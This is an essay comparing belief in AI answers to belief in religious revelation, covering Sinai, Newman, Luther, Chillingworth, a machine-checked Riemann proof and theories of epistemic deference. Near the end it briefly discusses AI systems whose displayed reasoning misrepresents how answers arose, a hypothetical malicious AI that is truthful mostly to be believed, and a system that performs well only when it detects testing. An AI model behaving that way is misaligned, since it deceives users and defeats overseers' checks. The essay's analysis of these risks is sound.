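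The Talmud's discussion of the verse is full of praise for the promise, in the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Angels tie two crowns on every Israelite, one for "we will do" and one for "we will hear", and angels take them away after the people worship the golden calf. A heavenly voice asks who told God's children the secret of the angels, who also act first and listen afterwards.

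The same page also gives a much less flattering account. The Israelites stood "at the lowermost part" of Mount Sinai, and Rabbi Avdimi takes this to mean that they stood underneath it. He says God held the mountain over them like a tub and told them to accept the Torah or die there. Rav Aha objects that if God forced the Israelites to agree, they could claim that the agreement does not bind them. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, answers that the Jews accepted the Torah again, willingly, in the time of Esther. His answer seems to concede that for several centuries before then they had an excuse for not keeping it.

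The Tosafists, medieval commentators on the Talmud, asked why God needed to hold the mountain over the Israelites if they had already promised to obey. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *He Overturned the Mountain upon Them*, the Tosafists thought the people might have gone back on their word when they saw the great fire at Sinai. People who promise before they know what is involved are more likely to change their minds.

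A heretic sees Rava studying so intently that he does not notice his fingers bleeding, and tells him that the Jews are an impulsive nation who put their mouths before their ears. He says they should have listened first, and accepted only if they could do what God asked. Rava answers with a verse from Proverbs, that the integrity of the upright guides them. Sefaria's *עשייה ושמיעה* quotes his answer in a set of texts on doing and hearing.

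Rava is describing trust between friends. A person whose oldest friend asks for a promise of help may be right to say yes before she knows what he wants. The heretic is describing a contract, which nobody should sign without reading. Whether the Israelites' promise was more like a promise to a friend or a contract depends on how well they knew God, and by their own account he had just brought them out of slavery. But they heard most of the commandments from Moses. In practice, a promise to do whatever God says becomes a promise to do whatever his spokesman reports, and later whatever the spokesman's successors say the report means.

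### A living teacher or a book

Christians divided over whether such successors exist. Catholics hold that Christ left his Church a teaching office made up of the pope and the bishops. In the Holy See Press Office's *General Audience* (2026), Pope Leo XIV quotes the Second Vatican Council, which said that a "living teaching office" interprets the word of God with Christ's authority. He explains that the council called what God entrusted to the Church a "deposit", a legal term for something its holder must preserve and hand on intact.

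Leo also says that the deposit develops and that the Church understands it better over time. These claims are in some tension, since development could mean adding to what was revealed. Catholics reply that a seed changes as it grows but is still the same plant. Leo takes this comparison from Newman, who made a strong case for the teaching office.

Dulles's *Newman on Infallibility* (1990) reports that Newman once attacked infallibility, the claim that the Church's authoritative teaching cannot be wrong, as the fundamental flaw of the Catholic system. He changed his mind in the book he wrote as he was becoming a Catholic. In the chapter reproduced as Newman Reader's *On the Antecedent Argument in behalf of Developments in Christian Doctrine*, he observes that Christians keep drawing new conclusions from what they first received, some true and some false. Scholars cannot reliably tell which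 are true, because birth, education and party also influence their judgment. Newman argues that since God presented Christianity as a guaranteed revelation, it is reasonable to expect that he guaranteed its true conclusions as well, which would require an authority outside the argument. Newman says God has not really given a revelation "if there be no authority to decide what it is that is given".

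He adds that Protestants had tried using the Bible as their guide, and that two or three people who agree today will disagree tomorrow. A living teacher has a real advantage over a book because he can tell people when they have misunderstood him. The Church's decrees also need interpreting, but people can ask the Church what a decree meant, and they cannot ask Saint Paul what he meant.

The weakness in Newman's argument is that he treats a need as evidence that it has been met. Sailors on a lifeboat need fresh water, but that does not make it likely that there is any on board. His argument also assumes that God wanted Christians to agree about doctrine, and the history of Christianity gives some reason to doubt that. The Church's unity is partly a result of expelling people who disagree, much as the rabbis became unanimous about the oven by excommunicating Rabbi Eliezer.

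Martin Luther, the German friar who began the Protestant Reformation, had attacked the teaching office three centuries earlier. His *Address To The Nobility of the German Nation* (1520) says that Rome has built three walls to protect itself from reform. If rulers try to punish the clergy, the clergy claim to be above them. If anyone quotes the Bible against them, they say only the pope may interpret it. If anyone threatens them with a council, they say only the pope may call one.

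Luther rejects the claim that only the pope may interpret the Bible, which he calls the second wall. He argues that popes have often been wrong and that an ordinary Christian may sometimes understand a passage better. He points out that Saint Paul corrected Saint Peter, and that God used a donkey to correct the prophet Balaam. He asks who could help Christians when the pope makes a mistake if nobody may use the Bible to challenge him. If the pope cannot err, he adds, Christians don't need the Bible and might as well burn it.

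The English theologian William Chillingworth, who had become a Catholic and then returned to the Church of England, made the strongest Protestant argument in 1637. In *Mr. Chillingworth's Judgement of the Religion of Protestants*, a selection published in 1680, he observes that a Protestant chooses his religion and then his church, while a Catholic chooses his church and then his religion. Either way, "every man is to judge and choose". A Catholic who submits to the pope has used his own judgement to decide that the pope deserves his obedience. Part of his evidence comes from verses in the Bible, which he has to interpret himself before he can accept the pope as their interpreter.

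Newman could accept this and reply that one judgement is safer than many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each of ten disputed doctrines. If these chances are independent, she has only about a 3 per cent chance of being right about all ten. If she is 80 per cent sure that the Church is infallible, following it gives her at least an 80 per cent chance of being right about all ten. Newman himself had once objected that a merely probable infallibility is useless, but he later answered that it is simply "a probable gift of never erring". People also had only probable grounds for believing that the apostles were infallible.

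The result depends on the woman being 80 per cent sure that the Church is infallible. If she were only 2 per cent sure, she would do slightly better by herself, unless a fallible Church is also a good guide. Chillingworth thought the evidence for infallibility was poor, since he had found "Popes against Popes, Councils against Councils". He also denied that anyone needed to get all ten right. He believed that the Bible states everything necessary for salvation plainly, so a point that honest and sensible people still disagree about after careful thought is not necessary for salvation.

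Chillingworth's rule implies that the Trinity is not a necessary doctrine, because honest readers of the Bible have disagreed about it and so it is not plain. Most Protestants would dislike that conclusion. Newman would say that a mystery comes to be treated as optional when nobody has the authority to defend it. Chillingworth could reply that God would not condemn people for failing to find an obscure doctrine.

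Chillingworth also noted that the loser of a land dispute has to obey the judge but may go on thinking the judge was wrong. A judge of religious truth wants people to believe the verdict, so Chillingworth thinks only an infallible one would do. By the same reasoning, the rabbis in the oven dispute did not need to be infallible as long as they ruled only on what people did. They burned what Eliezer had called pure, and they could do that without proving him mistaken.

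### What the go-between gains

After interpreting Pharaoh's dream, Joseph advised him to put a wise man in charge of storing grain, and Pharaoh chose Joseph. Joseph may have been sincere, and the famine came as he had said. But an interpreter whose readings nobody can check could recommend himself just as easily, and even an honest one will find it hard not to prefer the reading that makes him useful.

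Luther thought Rome had done this on a large scale. He complains that popes collected half of the first year's income from every German church post to pay for a war against the Turks, but spent none of it on the war. Such greed can exist without a monopoly on interpreting the Bible, but a monopoly protects it by making anyone who objects on religious grounds unqualified by definition.

As an Anglican, Newman remarked that people want to be rid of doubt in religion, so they readily believe, "on his simple word", a teacher who claims to be infallible. He quoted the remark after becoming a Catholic, still thinking it expressed a great truth, and used it to show that the Church meets a real need. But the same desire could help a fraud succeed, so people's relief at having an answer is no evidence that the person who gave it is right.

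Some go-betweens limit access to the reasons for a revelation as well as to its meaning. In the rabbinic passage about the heifer, only Moses learns why the law exists. Averroes thought only people who could follow a proof should reinterpret scripture. Such limits may protect people from confusion, but they also exclude most of the people who might notice a mistake.

Wider access to a revealed text helps people check its interpreters. Luther translated the New Testament into German so that people could compare a priest's teaching with the text. Most Germans could not read and still depended on someone to read it to them, but that person no longer had to know Latin. Readers could also now contradict each other in public, which Gamaliel and Newman both wanted to prevent.

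The rabbis kept their majority rule but recorded the minority's opinion. The Talmud introduces the story of the oven by quoting an earlier law code, the Mishnah, which gives Eliezer's opinion next to the majority's. Elsewhere, the Mishnah explains that it preserves minority opinions so that a later court can rely on them. A student today still has to follow the majority, but he can read Eliezer's opinion and may conclude that Eliezer was right.

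## How far does the comparison with AI answers hold?

A student who reads the Mishnah can find Eliezer's opinion and think through the case for it. People who get an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system often have no argument to think through, or one too long for anybody to read, though the answer may be correct. Several writers have compared such people to believers who accept a revelation.

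### Who has made the comparison

In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argue that since the Enlightenment people have gained knowledge in steps that others could test and teach. ChatGPT gives the result without the steps, so people may come to know more without understanding more. The three writers think that an apparently all-knowing machine could bring back "mystic religiosity", and that people might come to know the world in a third way, distinct from reason and faith.

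Believing AI answers that people cannot derive may not be new, since people have always relied on testimony, which they can accept without proof or religious faith. Some AI answers differ from ordinary testimony because no human ever worked them out, but Christians say the same about the Trinity.

The essayist Caveat Magister gave a more cheerful version of the idea in *Successful AI Will Usher in a New Era of Theology*, published in Burning Man Journal in 2018. He imagines that AI becomes cleverer and kinder than people and runs much of the world well. Scientists cannot follow its theories, so the best minds stop studying nature and study the machine's statements instead, as theologians study God's. He does not think this would be so bad, because theology takes logic and a sense of what counts as evidence. But his scholars start out knowing that the machine is right, while real theologians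 have had to argue about whether a statement came from God at all.

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message of January 2026, Leo XIV warns against relying on AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle" of all advice, which he thinks will make people worse at thinking. In his May encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he describes AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built". He also says that their speed encourages people to look for ready-made answers, and that easy answers "risk extinguishing the desire to ask questions".

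Leo also complains that people have always wanted the fruits of knowledge without the effort. Aquinas thought God had given them something very similar, since revelation spares people who are busy, slow or lazy from years of philosophy. So Leo, as a Catholic, can hardly object to receiving answers as such. His texts suggest a better objection, that AI imitates a person without being one. He says in the encyclical that these systems do not understand what they produce and can give people the illusion of a relationship with a real personal subject. Anscombe thought that believing someone meant trusting him for the truth, so if Leo is right, a person who believes a chatbot has nobody to trust in this way.

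### A proof that nobody has read

The best test of the comparison so far comes from mathematics. Prime numbers are whole numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any number. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true figure is 78,498. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some uninteresting ones. If he was right, the formula's error always stays below a small limit, which for a million is about 550.

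Mathematicians had used computers to check more than ten trillion of these points, and every one was on the line. This made them fairly sure of the result, but they had no proof and did not know why it held.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's system, Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge had tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just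 Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Other people checked the Lean version within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker then rechecked everything, and a second, independently written checker went through the nearly 1.5 million statements that the theorems need. Neither found an error. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues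 at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It passed six checkers the next day.

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are a long way from understanding why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician who has worked with Lean for years, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it does not prove. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear a colleague talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

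De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's result is not a proof, because a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. This seems too strict. Aquinas separated proofs that something is so from proofs of why it is so, and thought people could have only the first kind for God's existence. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the mathematicians lack something they wanted, but they lack an explanation, which is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

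### Which kind of truth it is

Aquinas's division between truths that reason can reach and mysteries is a good way to test the comparison, though Rubinstein and Buzzard were not writing about theology. The Riemann hypothesis belongs with the truths that reason can reach, because it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. It also fits the reasons Aquinas gave for revealing such truths, since few people could have found the proof, nobody did in 167 years, and those who tried made mistakes. Maier says that false proofs appear every year.

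The proof's length is much of what keeps people from following it. Someone reading a line of Lean every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years for the first version and less than a month for the short one, although the short one's lines would probably be much harder. A trained person could follow each step in either version.

No proof could do the same for the Trinity, since on Aquinas's account nothing that people know from the world shows that there are three persons in God. A theologian could write the doctrine in Lean, but only by adding axioms about persons and substance, and the computer would confirm only that the doctrine follows from them. This might still help with what Leibniz called upholding a mystery. If someone found a precise reading on which all the doctrine's statements were true together, the charge of contradiction would fail against that reading,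 though theologians would then argue about whether the creed meant that.

Mathematicians can also hope to stop relying on the source. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, who argues that mathematicians should value finding a proof less and digesting it more, so that a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Anselm wanted believers to seek understanding too, but expected them to keep believing on authority while they did. Once somebody writes a proof that people can read, mathematicians will no longer need Claude or the computer checks. In that respect Claude is much closer to Lessing's arithmetic teacher, who tells pupils the answer so that they can work towards it.

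### Why an explanation may never come

The readable proof may take a long time, and arguably nobody will ever produce the equivalent for many AI answers. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explaining as a search. The explainer has a network of connected ideas, some of which the listener already has. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to find one they share and lead the listener from it to the new one. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning might still understand a system that combines many weak predictions if the engineer compares it to getting several medical opinions. If the engineer starts with the mathematics, time will run out before the doctor understands.

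If the explainer has N ideas, K of them shared, and tries them one at a time without knowing which are shared, he will need about N/(K + 1) attempts on average to reach a shared one. With 300 ideas, that is about 30 attempts if nine are shared and 100 if only two are. So a few more shared ideas save many attempts when there are hardly any, and an explainer with more ideas takes longer if the number shared stays the same.

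The explainer does not know how much common ground the two sides share, and each failed attempt is evidence that they share little. If at the start he thinks any amount equally likely, his first attempt has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to about one in three, and after nine failures to one in eleven. At some point another attempt is worth less than the time it takes, and both sides may reasonably stop even though they have common ground. This can happen in the model even though both sides are honest and rational, want the same thing and communicate perfectly. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always need to trust AI systems whose answers they cannot follow. They admit that this is worse than having an explanation, because a person who only trusts an answer cannot adapt it or explain it to anyone else.

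The model leaves out the main difficulty in the Riemann case, which is length. It assumes that once the explainer finds a shared idea, the listener will accept the route from there, however long it is. Everybody knows the Lean proof's starting point and the whole route from it, but that route has 17 million lines, so explanation is harder than the model suggests. On the other hand, the model covers only one explainer and one listener at one time. Schoolchildren now learn algebra that only a few scholars could do in the sixteenth century, because teachers have had generations to find better ways of explaining it.

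Truong and colleagues do not discuss religion, but their model shows where the comparison with mysteries fails. An AI answer can be hard to explain because nobody has found a short enough route to it. According to Aquinas, there is no route to the Trinity from anything people know in this life, so even an explainer with unlimited time would fail.

Many chatbots now write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and users see this text or a summary of it. It looks like an explanation, but Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. They cite research in which a random explanation made people trust a system more. They want to discourage people from asking AI systems for reasons at all.

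An AI system's stated reasons are useful to someone who can judge them, even if they played no part in producing the answer. In the same way, a pupil who copies an answer and then writes out a correct calculation gives his classmates something they can check. But the stated reasons are dangerous to someone who can't judge them, because they only make the system seem competent.

### Answers that would be more like mysteries

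Some AI answers are harder to explain than the Riemann proof. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a system to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Eye doctors had not known this was possible, and they could not say what the system was responding to. They could check its answer by asking the patient, but they could neither derive nor explain it. They were in the same position as the thyroid patient, except that they had no doctor who understood the answer.

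A closer case would be an answer that people could understand but not prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent and usable list of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof. Suppose an AI system gave one of these statements as its answer. People could test it on as many numbers as they liked, but they could never prove it from those axioms. They might prove it from a stronger list, but then they would need a reason to accept that list. The answer would resemble Locke's example of the rebel angels, which people can easily understand but could not discover by reason.

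An AI system might also report what it is like to be an AI system. Nobody could check the report, and if the system's experiences were unlike anything human, its listeners might have no ideas to match its words, as in Locke's example of a creature on Jupiter with a sixth sense. This would be the closest parallel to the Trinity, which Christians regard as something God has told people about himself. Leo holds that these systems do not undergo experiences, so he would say there is nothing to report. If he is right, the report would be grammatical but meaningless, like Toland's nonsense word "Blictri".

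Finally, an answer might use an idea that no human could form, as no dog can form the idea of a calendar. Caveat Magister imagines roughly this. But people would find it very hard to tell such an answer from nonsense, or from an idea that nobody had yet explained well. The First Vatican Council told believers that the mysteries are beyond them, whereas people given an AI answer would know only that they had not understood it so far.

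### Whether the source can be wrong

Catholics believe revealed truths because, in the council's words, God "can neither deceive nor be deceived". Nobody can say this of an AI system. When Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's own thoughts about technology, it gave one real title, with the wrong date, and made up the rest. Later systems are far more capable, but they can still mislead people about how they reached an answer, because the reasons they display may not be the ones that produced it.

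Locke accepted that whatever God says is true, and he asked how anyone could be sure that God had said it. A woman who reads an AI answer knows which program produced it, but she has to ask whether the answer is true. These doubts can be equally large. If she is 80 per cent sure that God revealed a doctrine and certain that God is truthful, she should be at least 80 per cent sure of the doctrine. If she is certain that an answer came from a program that is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions, she should be 80 per cent sure of the answer. But she can reduce her doubt about the answer by testing the program on more questions of the same kind, and she has no similar way to test whether God revealed the doctrine.

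Leo says that systems which present statistical probability as knowledge offer "approximations of the truth" at best. That is a fair warning about an ordinary chatbot's answers, but it does not apply to the Riemann proof. A computer checked every step of the proof by fixed rules, so its readers do not depend on how Claude found it. In the same message, Leo advises people always to confirm AI answers independently. They can do this for a theorem or a train time, but they could not do it for an answer that resembled a revealed mystery.

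### What the answers are for

Aquinas held that God revealed what people need to know to be saved. Catholics also hold that this teaching is complete, although the Church may come to understand it better. It covers far less than people now ask AI systems, which will answer questions about subjects as varied as tax, tides and pet illnesses. Al-Sanusi's creed had fifty articles, while a heavy user of AI could accept more than fifty answers on trust in an afternoon.

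This makes Kant's complaint more pressing than it was in 1784. The man in his example needed a book, a pastor and a doctor, and one program can now do all three jobs. Kissinger and his co-authors think that people who use their brains less will lose some of their ability to think critically and to write. Leo fears that they will stop wanting to ask. The people who filled a lecture theatre to learn more about the Riemann proof seem to be evidence against him, but they were mathematicians who had wanted to know for years. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the cat needs a vet usually wants only the answer, as the fishermen did with their tide table.

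Kissinger and his co-authors also point out that ChatGPT may answer the same question differently later, or if someone rewords it. People can ask a chatbot what it meant, which is an advantage Newman saw in a living teacher. But Newman wanted a teacher who would settle disputes for good, and a company may replace a chatbot with a new version within months.

The go-between is different too. Leo writes that "only a handful of companies" are behind these systems, and in the encyclical he says that those who control AI could impose their own moral vision on others without people noticing. He asks for open discussion of the ethical rules that companies build into AI. Although Leo does not make the comparison, his argument resembles Luther's attack on the second wall, because if only one party may say what the rules are, nobody else can correct its mistakes.

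AI companies have rivals, which medieval popes mostly did not, so a person can put the same question to three different chatbots. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems if the companies trained them on much the same text, because the chatbots are then not independent witnesses, as Babbage's calculation required. People outside Anthropic could run the checks on the Riemann proof themselves, which mattered because Anthropic both announced the result and sells the system that found it.

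Aquinas thought that a slight grasp of the Trinity was worth having partly because Christians would see the truth fully after death. Users of AI lack this consolation, because nobody has promised them full understanding. They can hope to understand an answer through ordinary work, perhaps soon, if it is like the Riemann hypothesis, but they have no reason to expect ever to understand one that is beyond human minds altogether. In that case, Caveat Magister's scholars would go on interpreting the machine for as long as there were people. Some transhumanists, who want to improve human beings through technology, hope for minds that could follow such answers. Leo criticises this hope in the encyclical as a purely technical form of "salvation".

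### Angels, demons and careful neighbours

Since AI systems can be wrong, Aquinas's angels may be a better comparison than God. An angel knows more than people do, does not know everything, and sometimes carries messages. But Aquinas ranks angels' intellects above human ones in every respect, while AI systems are more uneven. ChatGPT could explain a difficult subject clearly within seconds and still invent most of a short list of references. Angels' knowledge also does not come from human beings, whereas ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of text that people had written, even though people may be unable to follow its answers.

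Kissinger and his co-authors ask what would happen if malice emerged in AI. Such an AI would be more like one of Aquinas's demons, which tell the truth about most things so that people will believe them about the rest. A long record of correct answers would not help people detect it, just as checking more answers could not help the villagers tell the honest stranger from the selective one.

A system could behave in much the same way without any malice. According to Kissinger and his co-authors, ChatGPT's makers shaped its answers partly with feedback from people. People can give useful feedback only on answers they can judge, so a system trained this way might become very reliable on those and stay unreliable on everything else. The closest parallel seems to be the farmer whose neighbours correct him about when to sow but never about the next world.

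People can test an AI system in ways they could never test a demon. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, restart it with no memory of the last conversation, and question several copies separately. They can also give it a problem to which they secretly know the answer, which catches a system that is right only when it expects someone to check. This works as long as the system cannot tell that it is being tested, which a demon, on Aquinas's account, would certainly have been clever enough to guess.

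### When to defer

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should accept an AI system's judgement in place of their own. He starts from Zagzebski's view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. He thinks this view looks even more attractive for AI than for human experts, since some systems are more accurate than any expert and never get tired. But he argues that the usual objections are also stronger for AI. Users will assume that such an accurate system has already considered whatever they know. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns people that they are out of their depth, but AI systems often give no such sign. And if a doctor drops her own reasons in favour of a verdict that comes without any, she has no reasons left.

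Lange therefore treats the system's answer as one strong reason among others. His rule is that a person should defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is, except in four situations:

1. the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system;
2. there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake;
3. an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
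4. the person has a reason of her own that the system has probably not considered.

A radiologist might use the fourth exception if the system classifies a shadow on a scan as harmless, but the patient has told her that he has lost ten kilos since the spring, which the scan doesn't show. If no exception applies, she should accept the verdict. Lange's rule then has the same result as Zagzebski's, so they differ mainly in whether the radiologist keeps looking for exceptions. That difference matters because someone looking for reasons to disagree has to keep up her skill at reading scans, and Lange hopes this will stop experts from losing it. He thinks few current systems meet his standard and that narrow ones for reading medical images come closest.

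Because of the first exception, Lange's rule would never let people defer to an AI system about anything like a mystery, however good its record on other matters, though he does not discuss this. People can test a system only on questions where they have some way to find out the right answer, and they have none for a mystery. The same rule would stop a Christian from accepting the Trinity from a prophet who had been right about everything else. She could reply that the doctrine comes from God, who knows everything, so it makes no sense to ask which subjects he is reliable on. That reply does not work for an AI system, because the first thing to ask about one is which subjects it is reliable on.
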